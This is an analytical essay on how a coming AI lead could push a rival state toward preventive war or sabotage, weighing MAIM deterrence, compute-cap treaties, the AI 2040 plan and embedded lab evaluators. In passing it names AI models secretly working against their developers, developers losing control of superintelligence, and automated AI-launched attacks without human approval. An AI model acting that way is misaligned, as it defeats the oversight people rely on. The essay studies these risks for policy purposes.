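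A coming shift in power creates a commitment problem. Suppose State A will soon be much stronger than State B. A could promise not to use its new strength to demand more, and B would gladly accept if a court could enforce the promise. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states know the promise would be worthless once A was dominant, so B may fight while its odds are still good. This can happen even if neither state is greedy or mistaken. In Fearon's account, B may fight even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept. Beijing could therefore have a reason to act against an American breakout even if it were certain that Washington would never start a war.

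Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large the shift has to be. Let Δ be the rise in A's chance of winning a war, and d the share of the disputed value that a war would destroy. If both states care mainly about the long run, B does better to fight now when

**Δ × (1 − d) > d**

Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but A's chance of winning a war will rise from 50 to 80 per cent. Suppose also that a war would destroy 15 per cent of what is at stake. If B fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 85 per cent, or 42.5 per cent. If B waits, A can demand the 68 per cent it could then expect from a war, leaving B with 32 per cent, so B fights now. If a war would destroy 25 per cent instead, B could expect 37.5 per cent from fighting and 40 per cent from waiting, so it would accept its decline.

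If the two states are evenly matched, A's chance of winning can rise by at most 50 percentage points. The condition then fails whenever a war would destroy more than a third of what is at stake, no matter how large A's lead becomes. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that. On this reasoning, B would not start a war it expected to turn nuclear, and the greater danger is a limited attack that B expects to stay limited.

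The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. A can try to buy B off with money, chips or better terms of trade, but it can hand over only so much at once, and it could later break its promises to deliver the rest. If power shifts slowly, the two can adjust their bargain as they go. Decades of faster economic growth would leave time for this, but there would not be enough time if the gap grew to 64-fold within 73 days, as in the fastest case for automated research.

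History gives the argument some support. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. In his reading, German leaders were more willing to risk war because they feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops such a system, mainly because of commitment problems. This is an inference from the theory, since no AI lead has yet been large enough to test it.

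Commitment problems can also lead states to war without the misjudgment that is commonly assumed to cause it. Powell points out that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became more certain about his aims and more certain that it could not satisfy him, which made war more likely.

### When a rival cannot see the dash

In the simple models, A's power grows by itself and B watches it happen. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, so B can try to influence the choice. If B could see every investment, it would threaten to attack before the investment made A stronger, A would decide not to invest, and there would be peace.

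If a state can develop a capability in secret, it may be tempted to finish it before revealing it to its rival. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and the state it attacks may turn out not to have been developing the capability. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that inspectors later found Iraq had mostly abandoned years before.

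AI fits this second situation better, because outsiders can see the buildings but not the models inside. Unlike a secret weapons programme, AI would also keep attracting commercial investment from American and Chinese developers even if neither government wanted a breakout. A threat that deterred every suspicious investment would therefore also have to deter a large part of each country's technology industry, which no government is likely to accept.

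### A worked case

A simplified case shows how B's decision depends on its evidence. Suppose B now holds half of what is at stake, or 0.5, and expects to keep only 0.2 if A breaks out. An attack would prevent the breakout but cost B 0.15, leaving it with 0.35. If B waits and thinks breakout has a probability q, it can expect 0.5 − 0.3q. It therefore prefers to attack if

**0.5 − 0.15 > 0.5 − 0.3q, or q > 0.5**

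The belief B needs is the cost of attacking divided by the loss that the attack would prevent, here 0.15 / 0.3.

Suppose B starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that A is making a dash. It then sees a warning sign, such as a leading laboratory that suddenly stops publishing while its power use climbs. The sign appears in 80 per cent of real dashes, but also in 20 per cent of harmless cases. B's new belief is

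**(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31**

B is now three times as worried as before, but still waits. If better intelligence cut the false alarms from 20 per cent to 5, the same sign would give

**(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64**

and B would attack. Over a thousand such situations, B would never attack with the cruder sign. With the better one it would attack 125 times, and in 45 of those cases A would not have been making a dash at all. Two crude signs would be just as dangerous as one good sign if they were truly independent, because B would again be 64 per cent sure after seeing both.

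Better evidence can also keep B from attacking. If B initially put the chance of a breakout at 60 per cent, it would attack without waiting for any sign. If it had the better source and the sign did not appear, its estimate would drop to 24 per cent and it would wait. American satellites had a similar calming effect when they disproved the missile gap.

Good monitoring may discourage dashes, as Debs and Monteiro would expect. B attacks on the crude sign only if it already thought a dash at least 20 per cent likely, but an initial belief of 6 per cent is enough with the better sign. If A knows that it is less likely to get away with a dash, it may dash less often. The count of 125 attacks would then be too high, since it assumes that A dashes as often as before.

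The cost of attacking can matter more than the quality of the evidence:

| Cost of attacking | Belief needed | Crude sign (31%) | Better sign (64%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17% | Attack | Attack |
| 0.15 | 50% | Wait | Attack |
| 0.25 | 83% | Wait | Wait |

Those who order covert sabotage probably think they have little to lose and won't be caught. A government that thinks so will act on poor evidence.

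The case leaves out several risks and options. If B's attack had only a 60 per cent chance of stopping the dash, B would need to be 83 per cent sure that A was dashing, and neither sign would be enough. A might also retaliate. Suppose B regards nuclear war as a loss of 5, ten times the value of everything it now holds. A 3 per cent chance of such a war adds 0.15 to the expected loss from attacking, and B would then gain nothing from an attack even if it were certain of the dash. B can also wait for more evidence, ask A for an explanation or choose a milder response, and A may be making the same calculation about B.

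Schub's *Are You Certain?* finds that certainty makes war less likely when the available information justifies it, but that leaders and advisers often think their information is more precise than it is. This error is most common when a state's diplomats take no part in the estimates, and when leaders have no combat experience. A government that treated a 31 per cent chance as "more likely than not" would attack on evidence that should have made it wait. Estimates about AI seem especially prone to this error because few diplomats can judge a claim about training methods, so a small technical group may produce the estimate alone.

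### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that a state that expects this has little reason to try. They call this system of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

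They think this situation arises without anyone designing it, since data centres are hard to protect and no major power would accept permanent inferiority. But they want governments to make it safer through steps such as better communication, ways to tell a dangerous project from ordinary commercial use, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill many civilians.

MAIM's name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that has already happened and that everyone can recognise, whereas MAIM threatens to interrupt research that might later become dangerous. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack crosses a clear red line. A training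 run has no equivalent moment when both sides would agree that someone has crossed a line.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made the most detailed case against relying on observation, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A rival can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, which spies may miss. He cites DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025, which surprised American officials because the company had used much less computing power than they expected. A fast breakthrough might be over before a rival noticed it, and research spread across many laboratories is hard to watch. Spying could also make matters worse, because an agent who monitors a laboratory's progress can steal its methods too.

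Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it is racing ahead. The United States then sabotages the programme, and China retaliates. In the opposite case, analysts miss a new model architecture and the United States never responds. If each side expects the other to attack as soon as it looks close to success, each has a reason to attack first.

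The fear of being struck first is a different danger from the fear of future weakness. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but each know that the other would gain by shooting first. He doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself. European leaders had lived at peace for years before 1914 with much the same weapons. But a first-strike advantage leaves less room for a bargain, so other disputes become harder to settle. AI sabotage would have this effect if the first side to strike could also disable the other's means of striking back.

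Arnold's doubts about algorithms look well founded, since the 2026 leaks revealed that models existed long before outsiders could tell what they could do. His point about scattered research is weaker for now. A handful of American companies use most of the computing power that goes into leading models, so a foreign intelligence service has fewer places to watch than he suggests. The DeepSeek case is also ambiguous. Officials misjudged the cost of a model that was catching up, and a country about to take the lead would probably attract closer attention.

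MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) comes from people who accept the use of force in principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2023 for an international ban whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI points out that any such threat works only if outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of progress in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems. If the last visible stage comes after the point of no return, the threat fails even when everyone believes it. A rival would then have to threaten to act much earlier, against activities that look less dangerous and that the other side would be less willing to give up.

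Arnold credits three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, with finding further weaknesses in MAIM. He concludes that it rests on fragile assumptions, though he still considers it a useful starting point and wants states to agree on clearer thresholds and more things to measure. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument for MAIM into three main claims. Suppose MAIM works only if a rival sees a mortal threat, the rival acts in time, and the leader gives way without escalating. If each had a 70 per cent chance and the chances were independent, all three would happen only about a third of the time.

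In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue against their critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them. Governments can still decide how dangerous those threats become. The original paper had partly anticipated Arnold's objection by proposing that AI itself might help with verification once development needed less hardware. Arnold replies that deterrence cannot depend on tools nobody has built.

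The reply is persuasive as a prediction of how governments might behave, but less persuasive as evidence that their threats would work. A state willing to sabotage a rival could still find out too late or hit the wrong target. Even a timely attack on the right target might only lead the victim to rebuild in greater secrecy.

### When would the threat be stable?

Threats of sabotage can calm a rivalry or make it worse, depending on how visible a dash for breakout is, how well a rival can sabotage it, and how long breakout takes. These three factors affect each other.

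In the hypothetical case at the start, State A needed 9 months to break out, and State B needed 4 months to find evidence and 2 more to understand it. If B could then carry out sabotage within a month, it would be ready in month 7, with 2 months to spare to confront A and give it a chance to stop. If A's breakout took only 5 months, B would have to order the sabotage in month 4, on the day its first evidence arrived, without analyzing it. If breakout took less than 4 months, B could protect itself only by attacking before it had any evidence.

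The threat of sabotage is a better deterrent when the rival can tell a breakout attempt from normal work, because the leading state can then avoid sabotage by not attempting a breakout. If the rival can't tell, holding back doesn't protect the leading state, so it has less reason to do so.

A greater ability to sabotage helps only if B can see clearly what A is doing, because A will then hesitate to make a dash that B could stop. If B sees poorly, the same ability makes an attack easier and a mistake more likely, as the top row of the table shows. The proposal to build data centres far from cities would save lives in an attack, but it might also make a government quicker to order one, because it would expect few deaths.

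Sabotage also has to gain enough time to be worth the risk. In the original case, B's full counter took effect 3 months after A's lead became usable, so sabotage would have to delay A by more than 3 months. Destroying hardware during training might cause that much delay. After training, A may have copies of the weights elsewhere and could run the model on other chips.

The threat may also be unequal. The United States has far more AI chips than China, so losing a site of a given size would remove a smaller share of its capacity. But China's laboratories are probably harder to penetrate. Each side could therefore think it is more exposed than the other.

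### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Deterrence of this kind is meant to discourage a race, but some Americans have argued that the United States should race and win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) collects the main statements of that view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that states that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

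Supporters of seeking a lead argue that if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and someone is going to build it, it would be better for a democracy to have it than for the Chinese Communist Party. They add that a comfortable lead would give the leader time to slow down and make its systems safe.

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises for the sake of argument but argue for a different conclusion. They argue that a decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a well-informed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. They cite a war game of an AI race in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players in a game don't have to live with the results, so this is weak evidence about how real governments would act.

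A rival that can spy on the project can copy the work and keep up, so the leader gains little by racing. Secrecy would prevent this but give the rival more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three cases in which the rival might still not attack: it has not understood what is at stake, the leader has hidden its progress, or the rival thinks it can still win. In the first case, there would be no reason to race. They think the second is unlikely for a project of this size. The third requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

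The case for a lead faces a trade-off, because a lead wide enough to allow time for safety work would also frighten the rival more than a narrow one would.

Katzke and Futerman describe two further dangers. A system powerful enough to defeat a major state's armed forces would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave them little time to learn how to control it. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would also hold enormous power over their own country, so an American project meant to defend democracy could make a coup much easier.

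They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. Their example gives each state these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But this result depends heavily on valuing a solo win at 2. A state that valued it at 12 would race whatever its rival did, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. So the disagreement is largely about how bad victory would be. Aschenbrenner's side expects to control the system and use it well, while Katzke and Futerman think the winner may face a war, a machine it cannot control or the end of its own democracy.

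They also admit that a government could rationally choose a risk it knew to be terrible. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it carries on. Reliable checks that cut the 20 per cent to 5 would reverse the decision, even if the government's values stayed the same.

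Neither side of this argument objects much to an ordinary technological lead. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying generally ahead of China, which they think the United States can pursue without such a race. If progress is gradual, rivals can keep up by spreading the technology through their own economies, and there may be no decisive point to reach first. But Beijing has to judge from outside which of the two Washington is pursuing, and this is hard because both have so far required the same chips.

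### Responses short of an attack

A rival that decides against sabotage still has several ways to protect itself, and each gives the leader something to worry about.

The most obvious response is to try to catch up. China could do this by making more chips, pooling those it has or improving its algorithms. It would need no one's permission, but making extra chips takes years, and Washington could see a sudden national effort to close the gap as an attempt at breakout.

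Espionage works faster and can reduce the fear that could lead to an attack. But each theft gives the leader a reason to tighten security, and the added secrecy renews the security dilemma by making the rival more fearful. Cold War governments tolerated some spying on each other's nuclear forces. Arnold notes that it is an open question whether the United States and China would tolerate similar spying on AI.

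A state that fears sabotage can disperse its chips among many sites, so that an attacker would have to hit more of them. A leader that put its whole project in one secure place would risk losing it all in a single attack. But dispersal makes large training runs harder and gives inspectors more places to watch. If both states dispersed their chips, each would be harder to sabotage and to monitor, so MAIM would lose both its threat of sabotage and its warning of a breakout.

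A rival could turn to its allies, who can supply chips, money and intelligence, or deny parts to the leader. This option is much better for the United States than for China, because the chip industry's main foreign suppliers are in countries with close ties to the United States. China would have to find other forms of pressure, such as offering its partners cheap AI services or restricting materials that chip makers need. These measures work slowly, so they would be little help against a breakout that took only months.

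Negotiation has to address the commitment problem, which the rising state could do by limiting its strength or sharing part of it. Fearon points out that the state may gain from this if it avoids an attack, and that European powers once did something similar when a state that won territory let its neighbours make compensating gains. An AI leader could accept a cap on its computing power or share access to its models. Giving up chips would be more credible than an easily broken promise not to use a capability, because the state would need time to replace them.

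A declining state can also test its rival's intentions while protecting itself. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a government that cannot tell whether a rising rival is friendly. If it trusts every friendly gesture, a hostile rival can easily fake one and be left alone. Limited containment lowers the reward for faking, so a cooperative gesture becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, those gestures are informative enough to prevent war even when power shifts a great deal. War remains rational only if the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. American export controls resemble this hedge only if Washington treats Chinese cooperation as a reason to relax them. If it would keep them whatever China did, Beijing would learn that cooperating brings no benefit.

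Chips are risky to bargain over because each concession changes the strength of both sides in the next round. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two went to war. Fearon later showed that such bargaining need not lead to war if each concession shifts power only slightly, a result that Powell qualifies. The danger comes when one concession shifts power sharply. If a war would destroy 15 per cent of what was at stake, Powell's analysis implies that a concession would have to raise one side's chance of winning by about 18 percentage points to make war certain. A yearly quota of chips, with a review before the next one, is therefore safer than a single sale of three million.

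## What could keep a lead from becoming usable before rivals respond?

In the timing test, a yearly quota on chips would lengthen breakout time by slowing the leader down. Other proposals would shorten a rival's detection, interpretation or response time by helping it see a dash sooner or prepare its defences before one begins.

### Capping training runs

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they expect developers to lose control of it. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but people could keep using existing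 models.

To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. It would also restrict research into better algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. It could respond to a project outside the agreement with sanctions and, if necessary, disruption.

How much this lengthens breakout time depends on whether the dash is secret or open. At the speeds used earlier for hidden sites, 1,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, and a site of that size is very hard to find. But the same site would need 40 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a state cheating on this scale could exceed the ceiling, but not by much. In an open dash, a state would expel the monitors and use the chips it had gathered for them to watch. A million chips could finish the larger run in about two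 weeks. The rival would know at once, but it would have little time to act unless the ban on research had left the dashing state without the methods it needed.

The most common objection is that such a treaty would give up the American lead. Scher and colleagues list this among its costs, along with leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They reply that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is too high to accept. They also think the lead is small, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

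That reply will not persuade a government that expects to control superintelligence. Such a government might still accept a cap because, as Fearon argues, a rising state can gain by limiting its own strength if this prevents an attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist today.

### Letting compute grow under joint control

*AI 2040: Plan A* would slow AI development. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Countries first declare their compute and pause new training runs, according to a reader's summary, *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*. After long negotiations, they resume training in data centres that each side can audit.

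From then on, most progress comes from adding chips. Companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body called the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. The two governments gradually raise a shared limit on capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on safety.

*Introducing Plan A* explains why the plan calls for continued progress instead of a standstill. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. Russia and the United States kept the START treaties going for decades, but the last one lapsed in 2026. If a deal will probably last only a decade or two, its members should use that time to make advanced AI safe, because a standstill would leave them where they started.

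### The dry tinder objection

If the deal fails, all the compute built under it becomes available for a race. Tom Davidson, whose estimates of the returns to AI research appeared earlier, compares this compute to dry tinder in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion (rapid, self-reinforcing progress in AI research) about five times faster:

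**speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)**

In the plan, compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and 100-fold again by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 then shrinks as follows:

| Deal fails in | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | about 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | about 14 hours |

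A state that broke the deal could also adopt every algorithm the Consortium had published and banned. Davidson says the harm depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an explosion was coming anyway, the plan makes it faster. But if a shortage of compute for experiments would have stopped one, the plan removes that shortage and may create the danger it was meant to prevent.

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working. If one state broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. Each country could hold in "cold storage", out of reach, as much compute as it had before the deal, so the threat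 would cover what it built afterwards.

This shortens response time drastically, which is necessary because a rival facing a 15-day explosion must detect the breach, confirm it and act within two weeks. By 2040 it would have only hours. Davidson doubts that anyone could build monitoring reliable enough to do this against a determined state, which might also send troops to defend its data centres or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism.

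Davidson worries most that the victim would choose not to act. In 2040 China would have 20 per cent of the world's compute and the United States 35, but the compute they held in cold storage would match their old shares of 8 and 80. Carrying out the threat would therefore reduce China from more than half of America's compute to a tenth. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy on both sides. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could launch the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies. The Soviet Perimeter system raised the risk of accidental war in a similar way.

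False alarms seem likely because AI has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack, an objection critics also make to MAIM. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, says the alarm would depend on experts agreeing that an AI project had become dangerous. It also notes that a state whose economy relied less on chips might start the mutual destruction simply to gain an advantage.

Davidson is sympathetic to the plan but leans towards starting with the opposite approach, freezing hardware and letting software advance slowly. Governments could add compute later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy compute they had already built. One contributor to the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that tight limits on compute supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

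The drawback is that software leaks, so every advance would help a covert project. Davidson thinks developers could reduce this problem by favouring algorithms that work only at large scale or on particular chips. More compute makes an open dash faster, while better software makes a secret dash easier. A government should choose between the two approaches based on which dash it is more likely to miss or fail to stop. Because large data centres are so visible and small ones so hard to find, the argument for freezing hardware is weaker than Davidson's figures alone suggest.

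### Would the deal help China, or whoever runs it?

Davidson also objects that the plan strengthens China, which would nearly catch up in compute and get every published algorithm. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be much better placed to win than it is now. He considers this a serious drawback, but thinks the lower risk of AI taking over outweighs it.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite doubt, that Beijing may see no need for such an invasive agreement. It puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, Washington would have more reason to want a deal. This is fair, but both governments must want a deal at the same time, and each will be less interested when it expects to win.

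The critic's main complaint is that the plan does not say how the two governments would settle disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The plan's author answered that even without fixed rules, open research and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation.

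Both treaties could also concentrate power in the governments that run them. Under the AI 2040 plan, inspectors could read much of what people ask AI systems to do. According to the critique, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run consumer services that store no data, compared with up to 100 billion without that protection. The plan's author replied that the plan could work with much more private use and that it gives more companies and countries access to leading models. The author also argued that surveillance would be worse if a few companies raced ahead in secret. Another reader was unconvinced because the governments that agreed to the plan could drop its privacy rules.

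### Showing rivals more

*AI 2040* proposes, as a near-term measure, limiting the gap between the models developers use internally and those they release. If developers had to release a model within two months of first using it, for example, rivals would learn that it existed within two months. But a public version can have safeguards that hide its most dangerous abilities, and a version without them would give those abilities to criminals too. The rule would also require a leader to help competitors catch up, because they could distil the released model. The November reports about unreleased models indicate that some staff at leading laboratories want to move in the opposite direction.

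Open research would help a rival interpret what it sees, because the rival would know roughly how much capability a given number of chips could produce. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, calls this openness the "beating heart" of the AI 2040 plan. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader proposed restricting such knowledge to people with security clearances, and placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant countered that if both governments learned of such an algorithm, each could secretly run it without the other being able to tell.

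### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer's offices and can examine models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, since some of the most severe risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally. Such tests would also come too late for breakout, because a state could use its lead during that internal period.

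METR had already tried something similar. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally during that month, so METR may well have known about the model before it leaked. If so, outside evaluators learned of a major advance without foreign governments finding out.

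On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same at his company. That month both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits. But as late as 5 October both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

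Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the AI evaluator METR had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may require redactions in a few agreed categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic employees may not give the team customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

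Accenture, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
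|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

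Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report a refusal to confirm. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

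### Why a foreign rival would not be reassured

These evaluators mainly ask whether a model might escape its developer's control. A rival government wants to know how far ahead the model is and what its owner will do with it, because even a model under its developer's full control could give the United States a usable lead.

Beijing would also have to trust evaluators whom an American company had chosen and the US government could order to keep quiet. It could not confirm that they had seen every model, and redactions could remove the details about compute and training that it most needed. If Washington took over a company's research, it could send the evaluators home. Neither company's pledge covers a Chinese developer, so Washington learns nothing about China from the pledges.

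Embedded evaluators can still help indirectly. If American officials read their reports, they are less likely to issue a sincere but wrong denial in a crisis. It would also be a warning sign if the evaluators suddenly stopped publishing, though Beijing might not be able to tell this from an ordinary contract dispute. To reassure Beijing directly, evaluators would have to include people it trusts or use equipment that both sides have checked, and either would bring back the problem of protecting secrets.

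### Preparing before a dash begins

A state can put much of its response in place before it detects a dash, which shortens the time it needs to respond. It can keep backups of vital control systems that work without outside networks, and practise restoring service after an attack. It can also protect its nuclear forces with the steps described earlier, such as adding decoys and securing command links. Measures that preserve second-strike capability also limit what a rival can do with a lead, however fast the lead grows.

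Preparations may fall short because nobody knows how good the attack will be. They can also alarm the other side. Extra launchers may look like the start of an arms race, and missile defences that protect cities from retaliation would make a first strike less dangerous for the state that has them. Decoys and better-protected command links are less alarming because they do little to help a state attack.

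Defensive access gives the people who protect important software early use of a new model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. When its partners fixed flaws in widely used programs such as Firefox, Chinese users benefited too. Such fixes would not protect military software that only one country uses.

Defenders abroad depend on the developer's home government for access to its models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its foreign customers from its American ones quickly enough, so it shut off Fable 5 for everyone three days after launch, according to *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*. On AISI's figures, a foreign defender with only open-weight models would face attackers with better tools for about 4 to 7 months, plus the time needed to install fixes. Giving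 a rival direct access to the model would close this gap, but sharing the fixes is safer because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

### What each measure requires

| Measure | What it changes | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training and monitored chips | Longer breakout time | A treaty between the United States and China, enforced worldwide |
| Growing compute under joint control | Longer breakout time while the deal lasts | A treaty, plus exposure of each side's data centres to destruction |
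| Limit on the internal-external gap | Shorter detection time | Companies, or a national law |
| Open research | Shorter interpretation time | Companies; a treaty if both countries are to take part |
| Embedded evaluators | Shorter detection and interpretation time, mainly at home | Companies |
| Hardened networks | Shorter response time, fewer uses for a lead | One state alone, with its infrastructure operators |
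| Survivable nuclear forces | Fewer uses for a lead | One state alone |
| Defensive access | Shorter response time | Companies and their home government |

The measures that would slow a dash the most are the hardest to agree on, and they would take time to put in place even after an agreement. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. A state that fears a dash before then has to rely on measures it can take alone or that companies will accept.

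When the timing is close, modest changes could be enough for a rival to respond in time. In the original example, State A needed 9 months to break out and State B needed 12 to counter it. If published evaluations cut detection from 4 months to 3 and interpretation from 2 to 1.5, and advance preparation cut the response from 6 to 4, B would need only 8.5 months and could counter A in time without a treaty. If A could break out in 3 months, B would be 5.5 months too late even with these improvements, and only a limit on A's dash or a nuclear force that could survive it would help.

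The harm from cheating also differs between measures. If A secretly breaks a cap, B may be worse off than with no agreement, because it has held back its own research. If A hides a model from its evaluators, B loses some warning but has given up nothing. Scher and colleagues would introduce their treaty in stages so that each side could test the monitoring before giving up much.
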